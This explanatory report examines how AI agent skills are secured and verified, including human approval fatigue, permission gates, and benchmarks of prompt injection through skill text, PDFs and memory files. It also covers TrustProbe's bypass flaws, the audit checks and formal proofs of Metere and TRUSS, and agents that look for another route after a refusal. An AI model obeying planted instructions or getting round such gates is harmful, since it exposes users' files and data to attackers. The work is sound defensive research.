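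These approval rates don't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. If one prompt in a thousand concerned a harmful action, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of prompts. Testing whether reviewers are paying attention requires mixing dangerous requests in with the ordinary ones and counting how many they reject.

Anthropic ran such a test. According to Hyrax, a secondary source, testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier, a model that judges each command, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Hightower (2026) gives the same two overall percentages. Anthropic was making the classifier the default when it published these results, so it had an interest in the comparison. A classifier's catch rate should also be weighed against the number of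 harmless commands it blocks.

People did better in an academic experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), which showed participants actions that went beyond what they had asked the agent to do. Those who reviewed every action approved 96 of 238 such requests (40.3%), even though each of them faced only seven overreaching actions and so had much less time to get tired than a developer at work.

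Prompts tire reviewers, and many also omit information that reviewers need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of them, the user had switched prompts off, often to avoid hundreds of questions per session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt displayed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run `total.py` has the same defect, because it looks routine but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

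A prompt about a single action can also hide the combined effect of a series of actions. The agent might read a payroll file, copy some figures into the spreadsheet and email the spreadsheet to the accountant, and each step could look acceptable alone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares four approval screens, using 80 volunteers who each made 12 decisions. One screen lists the agent's earlier actions in chronological order. Another presents the same facts but links them to their combined consequence. With only 20 people per screen, the experiment can detect large differences but not small ones.

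*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another way to do a task after a refusal. That helps when the agent finds a way that doesn't use private data, but it is a problem if the user objected to the action itself. Eric Brandwine of Amazon Security describes the same behaviour in Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d’humains pour surveiller certaines IA*. He reports much better results when Amazon told the agent why it had refused, for example because the action would damage a live system. An explanation may help with an honest agent, but an agent following an attacker's text could still try another way.

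### Should verification decide when to ask?

To reduce approval fatigue, Metere proposes that the runtime prompt people only about what nobody has verified. An examiner reads the skill once, and afterwards the gate no longer prompts people about declared actions. The remaining prompts would be few enough for someone to read. This is a reasonable way to reduce the number of prompts, and the log still includes every call.

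In Anthropic's test, people missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. If that figure roughly holds for other kinds of work, cutting a hundred prompts to five will save a lot of time but will not make the person a reliable check. Most of the protection would have to come from the gate refusing calls without asking anyone.

Some evidence also suggests that rules written in advance protect people less than they expect. In the experiment on overreach, one group wrote its own permission policy before the agent started. In the initial random sample of 94 participants, this group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the people who reviewed each action (95% confidence interval 10 to 40 points), though the size of the gap is uncertain because the group had only 16 members. With later recruits included, the policy-writers also approved 66.8% of the overreaching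 actions that still reached them as prompts, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed everything. This doesn't show that writing a policy makes people careless, because the policies had already determined which actions would produce a prompt.

A manifest resembles such a policy in that a general statement made beforehand replaces a question about the particular case. But the participants were writing rules for themselves, while a manifest could come from a professional examiner who has read the skill. The experiment doesn't test whether examiners write better rules, which is the central question.

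Metere's mapping from verification level to prompts is fixed, so it also doesn't account for how often a skill acts. The invoice skill sends one email a month. Approving it takes the bookkeeper a few seconds and can hardly cause fatigue on its own, so the firm gains almost nothing by relaxing the approval. For a skill that makes hundreds of calls a day, verification, a sandbox and a buffer for reversible changes are all worthwhile, and an operator would do well to reserve human approval for the few actions that are both rare and high-stakes.

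Another option is to replace the person with software. Brandwine says Amazon came to prefer automated permission policies over human review at high speed, because approvers become less careful as approvals accumulate. An attacker can't persuade a fixed policy to make an exception, but the policy handles only the cases its writer foresaw. A classifier such as Anthropic's can judge unfamiliar commands, but it is a model, and an attacker may have influenced the text it reads. The classifier therefore fits best between fixed refusals and human decisions, on calls that no rule settles and that are too frequent for a person to review.

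### Do deployed gates hold?

All this assumes that the gate works as designed. Wang and colleagues tested that assumption with TrustProbe, a tool that searches an agent's source code for paths by which a skill's text could reach a sensitive operation, such as running a command or opening a file. It then writes a test skill containing a unique marker, runs the agent, and checks whether the marker reaches the operation. The researchers count a flaw only if they also confirm a harmful effect. All runs used one model, DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash, in isolated test workspaces with dummy data.

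The researchers confirmed 104 flaws, with at least one in each of the 11 agents. Of these, 49 let a skill's author choose a command that the agent ran, 27 exposed files, and 22 allowed changes to files. OpenClaw had the most flaws, with 24. The researchers used permissive settings with no approvals for this count, so it reflects what a skill can do when unrestricted.

When Wang and colleagues gave the agents the same text as an ordinary user message instead of an installed skill, only 33 of the 104 flaws still worked. They attribute this to the special standing that agents give to installed skills. OpenClaw, for example, lists its skills in a mandatory section of the model's instructions and directs the model to read and follow the matching one. Only one of OpenClaw's 24 flaws still worked as an ordinary message.

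The drop from 104 to 33 probably exaggerates the effect of installation. All 104 attacks had already succeeded as skills, and because agents don't behave identically each time, some would have failed on a second try in any form. The approval test described below gives a rough idea of how many. It delivered the text as a skill again, and 31 of the 49 flaws that no control visibly blocked recurred (63%), compared with 32% for plain messages. That test's stricter settings may have changed the agents' behaviour in other ways, but installation probably does make an agent more compliant, by a factor closer to two than to three.

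The researchers also ran 633 real skills from public sources. In 743 of 2,963 trials (25.1%), part of the skill's text reached a sensitive operation through one of the flawed paths. This doesn't make the skills malicious, because a skill exists to tell an agent which commands to run and which addresses to contact. An honest invoice skill that names its own script could count as well. The figure shows how much ordinary work passes through unchecked paths. The researchers produced complete attacks by making small edits to copies of 15 of these skills.

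The approval test matters most for trust tiers. Eight of the agents have user-configurable approval controls, and these agents account for 89 of the flaws. Wang and colleagues switched each one to its strictest usable setting and repeated the attacks with no person present, so requests for approval were refused or stayed pending. The controls visibly blocked 40 attacks, another 18 failed to recur for no clear reason, and 31 still worked.

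| Agent | Flaws, permissive settings | Flaws left, strict settings | Why they survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 24 | 22 | No check on the file tools (19); the local command route skipped the check (3) |
| OpenCode | 17 | 0 | |
| Hermes Agent | 16 | 1 | A search tool started a shell outside the check |
| Kimi Code CLI | 12 | 6 | The program never loaded the user's deny rules |
| Qwen Code | 8 | 1 | An internal program ran outside the check |
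| Cline | 7 | 0 | |
| Pi Coding Agent | 3 | 1 | The check didn't cover reading files |
| Mistral Vibe | 2 | 0 | |

OpenClaw accounts for 22 of the 31 surviving flaws, and without it 9 of 65 survive. Three agents let nothing through, so a gate that covers the relevant operations can work. In nine cases, though, the user had set a rule that applied to the action and the software never checked it. Kimi Code CLI accepted deny rules in its settings but then evaluated an empty list, which a user could not tell from the settings screen.

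Documentation wouldn't reveal it either. Xia and colleagues rated eight products on whether their documentation and code showed that they determine and enforce permissions. All eight qualified on both, some only under certain configurations. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent appear in both studies. An operator who wants to rely on a tier should therefore test the gate with harmless calls that it should refuse.

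Nobody was there to approve actions, so the test measured only the software. If people had answered the prompts and stopped 13.6% of the attacks, as Anthropic's testers did, about 35 of the 40 blocked attacks would also have gone ahead, for a total of about 66 out of 89. This estimate is rough because those testers were judging commands in a different setting.

File disclosure was the least protected, with 14 of 20 such flaws remaining under strict settings. The designers had classified tools by whether they change anything and allowed those that only read. Metere's split between reversible and irreversible actions could lead to the same mistake unless the gate also denies undeclared reads.

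The other recurring fault was attaching a check to one tool when a different tool could perform the same operation. Wang and colleagues recommend placing the check where all routes to the operation meet and having it examine the arguments and file paths. Metere's gate sits where the runtime receives tool calls, so it would catch a second tool that reached the same file through the gate. It would miss a file that `total.py` opened while running, which only a sandbox around the script could prevent.

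## What does testing a skill show?

Even a gate that covers every route can't determine which skills should be allowed to act without approval. At Metere's TESTED level, part of the evidence comes from a trial, which checks only whether the runtime's log matches what happened. Other trials can test whether the skill did its task or whether the agent stayed safe under attack. The invoice skill could pass one of these tests and fail another, for example by calculating a wrong total and logging it accurately.

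### Does the log match what happened?

Metere's audit check compares two lists. One contains the changes to a fixed set of objects, such as the files in a folder, between the start and end of a run. The other contains the irreversible actions that the log records as approved and successfully executed. The check reduces each entry to an operation and its target, ignores the order and counts repeats. The run passes if and only if

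changes observed = actions approved and executed.

Metere calls this a biconditional because it has to hold in both directions. Every change needs a record, and every record needs a change.

Suppose a new version of the invoice skill also tidies up the folder. It overwrites the old summary and deletes a draft, and the bookkeeper approves both actions. The log and the folder could then disagree in four ways:

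| What went wrong | What the log records | What changed in the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Overwrite summary, delete draft | Overwrite summary, delete draft |
| The script also deleted a file without asking | Overwrite summary, delete draft | Overwrite summary, delete draft, **delete payroll** |
| Somebody forged a record | Overwrite summary, delete draft, **delete old bills** | Overwrite summary, delete draft |
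| The deletion failed, but the log says it worked | Overwrite summary, **delete draft** | Overwrite summary |
| The deletion hit the wrong file | Overwrite summary, **delete draft** | Overwrite summary, **delete payroll** |

The check fails in all four cases. It can't distinguish a forged record from a silent failure, because both leave a record without a change, but either way the operator learns that the log is wrong.

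Metere also describes what the check misses. It ignores the content of a change, so if hidden text in a PDF makes the agent put a thief's bank account number into the summary, both lists still contain "overwrite summary". Reading a file changes nothing, so a script could open the payroll file and send it out over its own network connection without adding an entry to either list. The check also doesn't identify who made a change. If the bookkeeper saves a file in the folder during the run, an honest run will fail. If an attacker alters the summary around the time the skill overwrites it, the two changes look like one and the run passes.

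Taken literally, the definition doesn't yet fit the invoice skill. The log's list includes only irreversible actions, so a spreadsheet written through the runtime's buffer would count as an unexplained change to the folder. The log does record the email, but sending it changes no file. To fix both mismatches, an operator would have to count committed buffer writes as executed actions and include the mail account's outbox among the objects the check covers.

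### What Metere's experiments confirm

In Metere's first experiment, a simulator created 10, 50 or 200 files with corporate-sounding names and let 2, 4 or 8 agents act on them for 5, 10 or 25 rounds. The agents had destructive roles, such as a "cleaner" that proposed deleting stale files. Metere ran each of the 27 combinations 200 times without a fault and 200 times with each of the four faults, inserted halfway through. The check passed all 5,400 clean runs and flagged all 21,600 faulty ones.

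Any correct program would have gotten this score, because the simulator inserted exactly the faults that the definition excludes, and each of them makes the two lists differ. A miss would have meant a bug in the code that compares the lists. For the same reason, the result did not change with the number of files, agents or rounds.

In the clean runs, the simulated operator approved every request, so the agents could overwrite or delete anything. All 5,400 runs still passed, because the log recorded the damage accurately. A skill that destroyed the firm's records with approval would also pass, and from the DECLARED level upwards, anything the manifest lists is approved automatically. Metere does not mention testing any particular skill, so the 27,000 runs are evidence that his code works, not that any skill is safe.

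The second experiment more closely resembles real attacks. Language models from ten families wrote 9,724 payloads for agents connected to the messaging services Discord and Telegram. Of these, 4,816 were meant as attacks and 4,908 were legitimate.

| Runtime | Attacks blocked | Legitimate payloads blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0.0% | Not reported |
| Open-source version, with the audit check and a scanner for sensitive data | 76.3% | 0.0% |
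| Full version, which also monitors behaviour | 80.2% | 0.6% |

Metere attributes the misses to the attacking models, some of which refused to write an attack, produced garbled output, or proposed an action that turned out to be harmless. All of these attempts stayed in the count. He reports a 100% detection rate when a payload contained a real fault.

The explanation is plausible, but it makes the headline figures hard to interpret. Metere doesn't say which version of the runtime achieved the 100%. If it was the open-source version, the roughly 190 extra payloads that the full version blocked contained no real fault, and blocking them proves little. If it was the full version, the open-source version missed some real attacks. The definition of a real fault appears to follow the four types in the table above, so an attack that puts a false account number into an approved message might not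 count as one. Metere's company, Enclawed, develops the runtime he tested.

### Does the skill do its task?

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether skills help by having an agent attempt each task in a fresh container, both with only the instructions and with skills that people have written for that kind of work. A fixed program decides whether each attempt passed, and the difference in pass rates is the skills' contribution. The SkillsBench results that Jiang and colleagues cite come from its first version, which had 86 tasks and 7,308 runs, according to the survey *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026). In that version, human-written skills raised the pass rate by 16.2 percentage points, while skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered it by 1.3. Agents did worse with skills on 16 of the 84 tasks compared.

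The latest version has 87 tasks and covers 18 combinations of model and runtime, each run three times per task. The average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 points. The result is close to the first version's partly by coincidence, because both the tasks and the models have changed. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) found that the current set shares only 79 tasks with an earlier 86-task snapshot, and that some of the shared tasks had new instructions, skills or environments.

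All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. Because a strong model has less room to improve, Li, Liu and colleagues also report the share of its failures that the skills removed:

g = (pass rate with skills − pass rate without) / (1 − pass rate without).

In OpenHands, an open-source agent runtime, skills raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 51.5% to 67.3% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 26.9% to 50.1%. DeepSeek gained many more percentage points, but skills removed about a third of each model's failures.

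Vals AI runs the same benchmark on newer models. In its *SkillsBench* (2026), updated on November 19, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash leads with 69.8% when skills are available. Claude Fable 5.1 reaches 61.6%, Claude Opus 5 60.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 54.1%. Even the leading model therefore fails about three in ten attempts when it has a suitable skill.

Skills that models write for themselves look worse in the latest version of Li, Liu and colleagues' study than in the first. All three combinations tested scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with these skills than with no skills. Sometimes the agent never found the skill it had written, sometimes writing the skill took effort away from the task, and sometimes the skill was wrong but confidently worded. Metere treats self-written skills as untrusted for security reasons, and these results add a reason to doubt that they work.

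Human-written skills also lowered performance on 13 of the 87 tasks. The researchers reviewed the runs and found skills that prescribed an unnecessarily heavy procedure, replaced a better method the model would otherwise have used, or relied on a program the agent couldn't debug. Some of the 13 drops may be due to chance, since each task had 54 runs per condition and the largest drop, 7.4 percentage points, amounts to four runs.

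These averages describe expert-written skills on tasks that suit them, so they don't carry over to any particular marketplace skill. Evaluating Evals' *SkillsBench Review* praises the paired design but questions whether the benchmark reflects how people develop and use skills. *SWE-Skills-Bench*, which the same survey describes, is closer to the marketplace because it applies paired testing to 49 public software-engineering skills on about 565 task instances.

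An examiner could test the invoice skill the same way, by running the agent with and without it on bills with known totals. A capable model might total the bills just as well without the skill, in which case the firm would take on the risk of a stranger's skill for no benefit. NVIDIA already publishes the difference between the two results for its own skills in Codex and Claude Code, but a publisher's scores for its own products need an independent check.

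A correct spreadsheet also doesn't prove that the skill produced it. Xia and colleagues point out that loading a skill's instructions doesn't show that the agent followed them. They mapped eight products and rated a responsibility as only partly met or not established 15 times, and 14 of those ratings concerned recording evidence and learning from it. An examiner may therefore struggle to tell from a product's records which skill influenced a result. Because the verifier inspects only the result, a skill that also copied the invoices to its author would score the same as one that didn't.

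### Does the agent stay safe under attack?

*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) turns 47 SkillsBench tasks into 155 attacks. The user's request is always harmless, and the attack is in something the agent consults, such as the skill's instructions, a helper script, a memory file or a reference document. For each attack, a program looks for traces of one specific harmful act, such as leaked content in the final file.

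| Runtime | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.5% | 40.0% |
| Claude Code | GLM-5.1 | 33.5% | 37.4% |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.7 | 34.2% | 20.6% |
| Codex | MiniMax-M2.7 | 33.5% | 17.4% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 38.7% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3 Flash | 48.4% | 39.4% |
| Kimi Code CLI | Kimi-K2.5 | 49.7% | 31.0% |
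| Codex | GLM-5.1 | 50.3% | 36.1% |

GPT-5.5 in Codex completed the most tasks of any combination, but more than four in ten attacks on it succeeded. A high task score is therefore weak evidence of safety. These results date from May 2026 and don't cover models released since.

Attacks that misled the agent through its reading material, such as false examples or references, succeeded 58.7% of the time on average, compared with 19.2% for attacks through tampered programs and loaders. Agents seem to resist suspicious code better than suspicious text, which is a problem for skills that consist mainly of text.

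Jin and colleagues also ran 60 of the cases without the attack, using GPT-5.4 in Codex. The agent completed 50.0% of these tasks without the attack and 31.7% with it. Some attacks succeeded even though the agent completed the task in full, so a user who checked only the result would not have noticed them.

In tests of two defences on the same 60 cases, written guidance for Codex about what to trust lowered the number of successful attacks but also the number of completed tasks. Runtime guardrails in Claude Code blocked several risky calls without lowering the overall attack rate. Blocking some dangerous calls is therefore poor evidence that a runtime is safe, because an attack may succeed another way.

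The measurements have some error. Two language models reviewed whether each case's program tests for the attack described. One judged that it does in 87.1% of cases, and the other in 95.5%. Three human experts had also reviewed every case and revised the doubtful ones.

According to *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution*, the *Skill-Inject* benchmark pairs 23 skills with hostile instructions to make 202 tests, in categories from data theft to ransomware. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) uses 327 real skills to test the stages before and after a skill runs. One of its attacks puts invented ratings and certifications into a skill's description, so a certificate has to reach the runtime through a channel that the skill's author can't write to.

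These benchmarks all rate agents or defences. None gives a single published skill the safety score that a certificate needs. To score the invoice skill, an examiner would have to run the agent on the model and runtime the firm will use, plant hostile text in sample bills, and count how often the agent obeys it.

### Contracts, and repairing a skill from its failures

Testing a skill gets easier if the examiner states in advance what would count as failure. A skill contract does this by listing the properties a skill must have and how to observe each one. "Sends mail to one address only" is a suitable property because a log of outgoing mail could show a violation, whereas "handles data responsibly" is too vague to test.

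Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2027), in *TRUSS*, use such a contract to generate skills automatically. It has nine properties:

| Property | What it requires | When TRUSS checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Control integrity | No instructions that hijack the task | Before the skill runs |
| Access boundary | Only authorised data | Before |
| Execution integrity | Only code from a trusted source | Before |
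| Lifecycle isolation | Nothing left behind after the task | Before and during |
| Resource boundedness | Effects within a set budget | Before and during |
| Composition integrity | Trust limits kept when components combine | Before and during |
| Transaction safety | External transactions follow the declared policy | Before and during |
| Evidence integrity | Reported results match what happened | During |
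| Authority integrity | Valid authority for consequential actions | During |

A model writes a skill, and TRUSS checks the whole package against the contract and evidence that the procedure can work. If the skill passes, an agent tries it in a disposable sandbox with made-up data and simulated web services. A broker reviews each action before it takes effect, and blocked attempts still count as violations. TRUSS then traces each failure to the passage in the skill that caused it, and a model rewrites that passage. The new version gets a new hash and starts again from the first check, because a repair may introduce a different fault.

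The loop ends when no obligation remains open for the scenarios tried, and TRUSS labels the skill certified. If the budget runs out first, TRUSS labels the skill uncertified and attaches a list of the unresolved problems. Examiners of human-written skills could usefully publish the same kind of list.

Most systems that let agents build up their own skills check far less. In the comparison by Badhe and colleagues, some run unit tests before saving a skill, some have a language model evaluate it, and at least one saves skills with no check.

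Zhang and colleagues report that TRUSS identified every sabotaged skill among 84 clean and sabotaged pairs from *Skill-Inject*, with no false alarms. A language model that only read the skills found 19% of the sabotaged ones. In their tests on SkillSafetyBench, repair reduced successful attacks from 60 to 30 of the 155 cases with GPT-5.5, and from 72 to 46 with GPT-5.4. On 187 tasks from a benchmark for generating skills, agents completed 17.1% without skills, 29.9% with a model's first draft and 52.9% with the TRUSS version.

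The first drafts helped here, while the self-written skills in SkillsBench did harm. One likely reason is that this benchmark gives models source material to write from and, in the setting behind these figures, a task description too.

TRUSS also scored 100% for safety on those 187 tasks, but that figure comes from three probes per skill, judged from events that TRUSS's own broker recorded. It shows that the skills met the standard TRUSS had revised them to meet. On SkillSafetyBench, where other researchers wrote the attacks and the programs that detect them, a fifth to nearly a third of attacks still succeeded after repair. That result is a better guide to how a certified skill would fare against an attacker who hasn't read the contract. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this kind of certification depends on which scenarios the test covers and which model runs the skill.

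### Why the same skill passes one test and fails another

The safety of the repaired skills in *TRUSS* depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.5 completed 52.9% of the SkillSafetyBench tasks safely with them, and GPT-5.4 completed 23.9%. A certificate based on the GPT-5.5 result would mislead a firm that uses GPT-5.4, even though both models come from the same product line.

The runtime matters too, but how much depends on the model. In Codex, 50.3% of attacks on GLM-5.1 succeeded, compared with 33.5% in Claude Code, but MiniMax-M2.7 was almost equally vulnerable in both. In SkillsBench, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 61.2% of tasks with skills in Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands, while GPT-5.5 did about equally well in Codex and OpenHands. An examiner therefore can't test a skill in one runtime and apply a standard correction for the others.

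Results also vary when nothing has deliberately changed, because a model may choose different steps each time. Two teams have run SkillsBench on some of the same models in OpenHands, each with three trials per task:

| Model | With skills, Li, Liu and colleagues | With skills, Vals AI | Gain, Li, Liu and colleagues | Gain, Vals AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 67.3% | 62.2% | 15.8 points | Not listed |
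| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.1% | 59.2% | 8.4 points | Not listed |
| MiniMax M3 | 53.0% | 51.5% | 23.3 points | 25.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.2% | 49.1% | 13.6 points | 21.2 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 41.7% | 40.6% | 18.8 points | 21.3 points |

The scores differ by one to five points, enough to put GPT-5.5 well ahead of Opus 4.8 in one column and only slightly ahead in the other. The gains differ by up to 7.6 points. Chance probably doesn't explain all of this, since the teams may have used different settings or software versions. A certificate would have the same uncertainty, because its examiner and users won't have identical set-ups either.

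SkillSafetyBench has been repeated in a similar way. Jin and colleagues found that about 65 of the 155 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 in Codex, and Zhang and colleagues counted 60 before repair. For GPT-5.4, the counts were 69 and 72, respectively. Totals this close can hide larger changes in individual cases, because an attack that starts to succeed offsets one that stops.

This makes one of the *TRUSS* results surprising. Across the two models, 178 attacks had failed before repair, and none of them succeeded afterwards. If each had just a 2% chance of succeeding on the rerun, the probability of seeing no successes would be about 3%. Either the outcomes of individual attacks are quite stable, or the repairs also protected skills that had resisted the first attempt.

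A single skill has too few tasks for such variation to average out. If the invoice skill gets the total right 80% of the time, it will pass three trials in a row about half the time. Even a skill that passes 40 trials in a row could have a failure rate of 7%, by the same calculation as for clean supervised runs.

Attack tests need repetition even more. If a hidden instruction in a PDF works one time in five, a single trial misses it 80% of the time, and an examiner needs 14 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. The main SkillSafetyBench results come from one run per case. An attacker can send the same PDF to a thousand firms, so even an instruction that works one time in a hundred would succeed at about ten of them.

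## Can a skill's limits be proved in advance?

Running the invoice skill 40 times shows an examiner how it behaved in those 40 runs, but a proof would cover every run, including those in which a supplier's PDF contains hostile instructions. Metere's top verification level, FORMAL, requires such a proof, but the paper that introduced the level did not explain how to produce one. Later the same month, *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) proposed a way to reach it.

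The property he sets out to prove is capability containment, which means that a skill never uses a capability its manifest did not declare.

### Containment as a claim about every session

Metere starts from a trace, the ordered list of everything that the model requests and the scripts do in one session:

τ = e₁ e₂ e₃ … eₖ

Each entry pairs a capability with a target, such as `fs.read` with the invoice folder. Let Π(τ) be the set of capabilities in the trace once the targets are dropped, and let D be the set that the manifest declares. The session is contained if and only if

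Π(τ) ⊆ D.

A session is contained if every kind of action in it is listed in the manifest. For the invoice skill, D has four members: `fs.read`, `spawn.proc`, `fs.write.rev` and `publish`. A session that reads the bills, runs the script, writes the spreadsheet and sends the email is contained. If `total.py` also opens a connection to its author's server, the trace gains `net.egress`, which is not in D, so containment fails.

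Verifying a skill requires either a machine-checkable certificate that the skill follows the rule in every session, or one session in which it breaks the rule.

### Why scripts and the model need different methods

The rules of Python determine what `total.py` does with any given input. We can therefore define E(p) as the set of all effects that a script p could have on any input, and try to work it out from the script's text. No algorithm can compute E(p) exactly for every possible script. This follows from a theorem that the logician Henry Rice proved in the 1950s. Metere overstates the case by calling the set computable, but his method needs only an estimate that leaves out no possible effect.

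The instructions in a SKILL.md file don't determine which tool calls the model will make. Given the sentence "email the spreadsheet to the accountant," the model's choice of tool call also depends on its weights, everything else in its context window, and the random sampling by which it picks each word.

Metere therefore treats the model as an adversary that may request anything at any time, rather than trying to predict it. He then has to find out what the scripts can do and make sure that the model's undeclared requests have no effect. He also compares scripts to deterministic physical systems and models to random ones, with differential equations for each, but none of his theorems uses those equations.

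### Estimating what a script could do

Metere analyses the scripts with abstract interpretation, a technique Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. The analyser runs through the program using summaries instead of actual values. A file path becomes a pattern such as "anything under this folder", and a number becomes a range. A rule for each instruction gives its possible effects. Opening a file for writing, for example, adds `fs.write.irrev` with the summary of the path. At a branch, the analyser keeps the effects of both sides. At a loop, it reanalyses the body until the summaries stop changing, and makes them coarser if this takes too long.

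When the analyser can't summarise part of a script, it records "any effect at all". This happens if the script builds text and then executes it as code, or starts another program that nobody has analysed. The resulting set Ê(p) contains E(p) and may be larger. If Ê(p) lies within the declaration, so does E(p). However, the analyser may raise false alarms, rejecting a script for something it would never do.

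Suppose `total.py` takes the folder's path as an argument, extracts the text of each bill with a PDF library, and saves the summary itself. An honest author might be surprised by the result:

| What the script does | Inferred effect | Within the manifest? |
|---|---|---|
| Opens files in whatever folder it receives | `fs.read` on any path | No, the manifest names one folder |
| Calls the PDF library | Any effect, unless somebody has analysed the library | No |
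| Saves the summary itself | `fs.write.irrev` on the summary | No, the manifest declares a reversible write |

The author could fix all three by hard-coding the folder in the script, supplying an analysed library, and returning the total so that the runtime writes the file. These changes would make the skill safer even without a proof.

Metere's worked example is a skill that fetches web pages from one domain and summarises them. It declared network access and reading from a cache folder, but the analysis showed that its script also wrote to the cache. The operator could then either declare the write or change the script. Metere expects the method to most often catch this kind of drift, where a script changes but its declaration doesn't. The example mistakenly classes the script's own write as reversible, although his rule treats opening a file to write as irreversible.

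Metere's theorem for this step is that if the analyser's estimate stays within the declaration for every script, then so does every real execution. It holds only if the analyser never underestimates. For the engine, he suggests three existing tools, Semgrep, CodeQL and Pyright. Semgrep and CodeQL are built mainly to find bugs, and they miss some in order to limit false alarms, while Pyright checks types. A vendor would have to do a lot of work before any of them could support the theorem for arbitrary Python.

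The software Metere has released doesn't use them by default. It searches scripts for text patterns that signal a capability, and treats the most common ways of executing text as code as "any effect". The theorem doesn't cover this kind of analyser, which misses anything the writer of its patterns didn't think of, such as a library function with an unfamiliar name that deletes files.

### Tool calls that must match the manifest

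To block the model's undeclared requests, Metere uses refinement types. An ordinary type tells a compiler that a value is, say, a whole number. A refinement type adds a condition, for example that the number lies between 0 and 255, and the compiler rejects any program that might pass along a value without having established the condition. Metere applies this to the function through which the runtime carries out tool calls:

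dispatch : { e : Envelope | cap(e) ∈ D } → Result

An envelope is a tool call, and cap(e) is the capability it needs. The function accepts an envelope only if the manifest declares that capability. If hidden text in a PDF leads the model to request a payment, the request never reaches the payment system, because `pay` is not among the invoice skill's four declared capabilities.

Metere describes this as an error that the compiler catches before the program runs. That can't be true of the model's requests, since the model writes them after the program is compiled. The program has to inspect each envelope when it arrives, and his released version does, raising an error if the capability is undeclared. The compiler can guarantee that every route includes this inspection.

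That guarantee would still be valuable. Wang and colleagues found agents that checked one tool but not another with the same power, and a compiler could refuse to build such a program. The guarantee would not have helped with Kimi Code CLI, which ran its check against an empty list of rules. The method also depends on the dispatch function being the only way to reach the outside world. Metere proposes to establish this once, by inspection or with a separate analyser. This condition often failed in the agents that Wang and colleagues attacked.

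This method cannot cover scripts because they can act without sending an envelope, so the static analysis has to come first.

### Searching every sequence of calls

The last method, bounded model checking, is applied to the audit check, which tests whether recorded, approved actions match the observed changes one to one. The method searches all sequences of calls up to a chosen length for one that changes the world without an approved record in the log. It does not cover longer sequences.

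The search doesn't need the full content of each call. Metere reduces every call to one of the declared capabilities or to a single symbol, OUT, that stands for everything undeclared. The invoice skill has four capabilities, so each call is one of five symbols, and the number of sequences of eight calls is

(|D| + 1)⁸ = 5⁸ = 390,625.

A computer can simulate the gate and the log for every possible sequence of calls up to a set length, and either report a sequence that breaks the rule or establish that none exists. Metere considers this manageable for up to ten capabilities and eight calls, or about 214 million sequences.

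Eight calls is a short session, and an agent that opens each PDF with a separate call would exceed it in a month with ten bills. Metere justifies a bound on the grounds that the runtime repeats its audit check whenever it empties its transaction buffer, typically after about 100 calls, so the search only has to reach that far. But 100 calls allow 5¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹, sequences, which is too many for any computer to list. In the worked example, he reports covering 100 calls in a few seconds with Z3, a solver that reasons about logical formulas instead of listing cases. The released software lists the cases without a solver, so by default it covers less than a tenth of the calls between checks.

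The search also reveals very little about the skill. The released version identifies each search by a hash of the declared capabilities and the length limit, which includes nothing from the skill's scripts or instructions. An honest invoice skill and a malicious copy with the same four capabilities would apparently get the same search and the same verdict. The search examines a simplified model of the runtime's gate and log, so a real runtime that was missing a check would pass unless the model contained the same mistake.

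The published formula also covers only one direction of the audit check. A change without a record counts as a violation, but a record without a change, such as a forged log entry, does not.

### A proof that the runtime can recheck

Somebody has to deliver this evidence to the firm that will run the skill. Metere borrows the idea of proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula described in 1997. The producer ships a program together with a proof, and the recipient checks the proof mechanically without having to trust the producer. A skill at FORMAL would carry four extra files:

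| File | Contents | What the runtime does when it starts |
|---|---|---|
| `static.json` | Each script's inferred effects, with the analyser's version | Repeats the analysis and compares |
| `types.proof` | The type checker's result | Checks the dispatch function against the manifest again |
| `smt.unsat` | The search problem and its negative result | Repeats the search |
| `manifest.attest.json` | Hashes of the other three files, signed | Checks that the signer may vouch for FORMAL |

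If somebody adds a file-deleting line to `total.py` after the examiner has signed the bundle, the runtime's fresh analysis will differ from the stored one. This improves on the DECLARED level, which relies on an examiner's word that she read the files. Here the firm's own runtime repeats the analysis, so the check doesn't depend on how carefully she read them.

The firm still has to trust the analyser, the type checker, the solver and the runtime. Metere proposes naming the exact versions, auditing them once and reusing the audit. Repeating an analysis protects against a dishonest producer but not against a gap in what the tool detects. If the analyser misses one way of opening a network connection, it will miss it for both the examiner and the firm, and their results will agree.

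One rule in the protocol seems mistaken. If a recheck fails, the runtime lowers the skill to DECLARED and records the reason, although other passages say it refuses the skill altogether. At DECLARED, an invoice skill whose proof had just failed could keep sending its email without approval. Because a failed proof is a reason to suspect tampering, it would be better for the runtime to refuse to load the skill, or at least drop it to UNVERIFIED.

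### The composition theorem and what it leaves out

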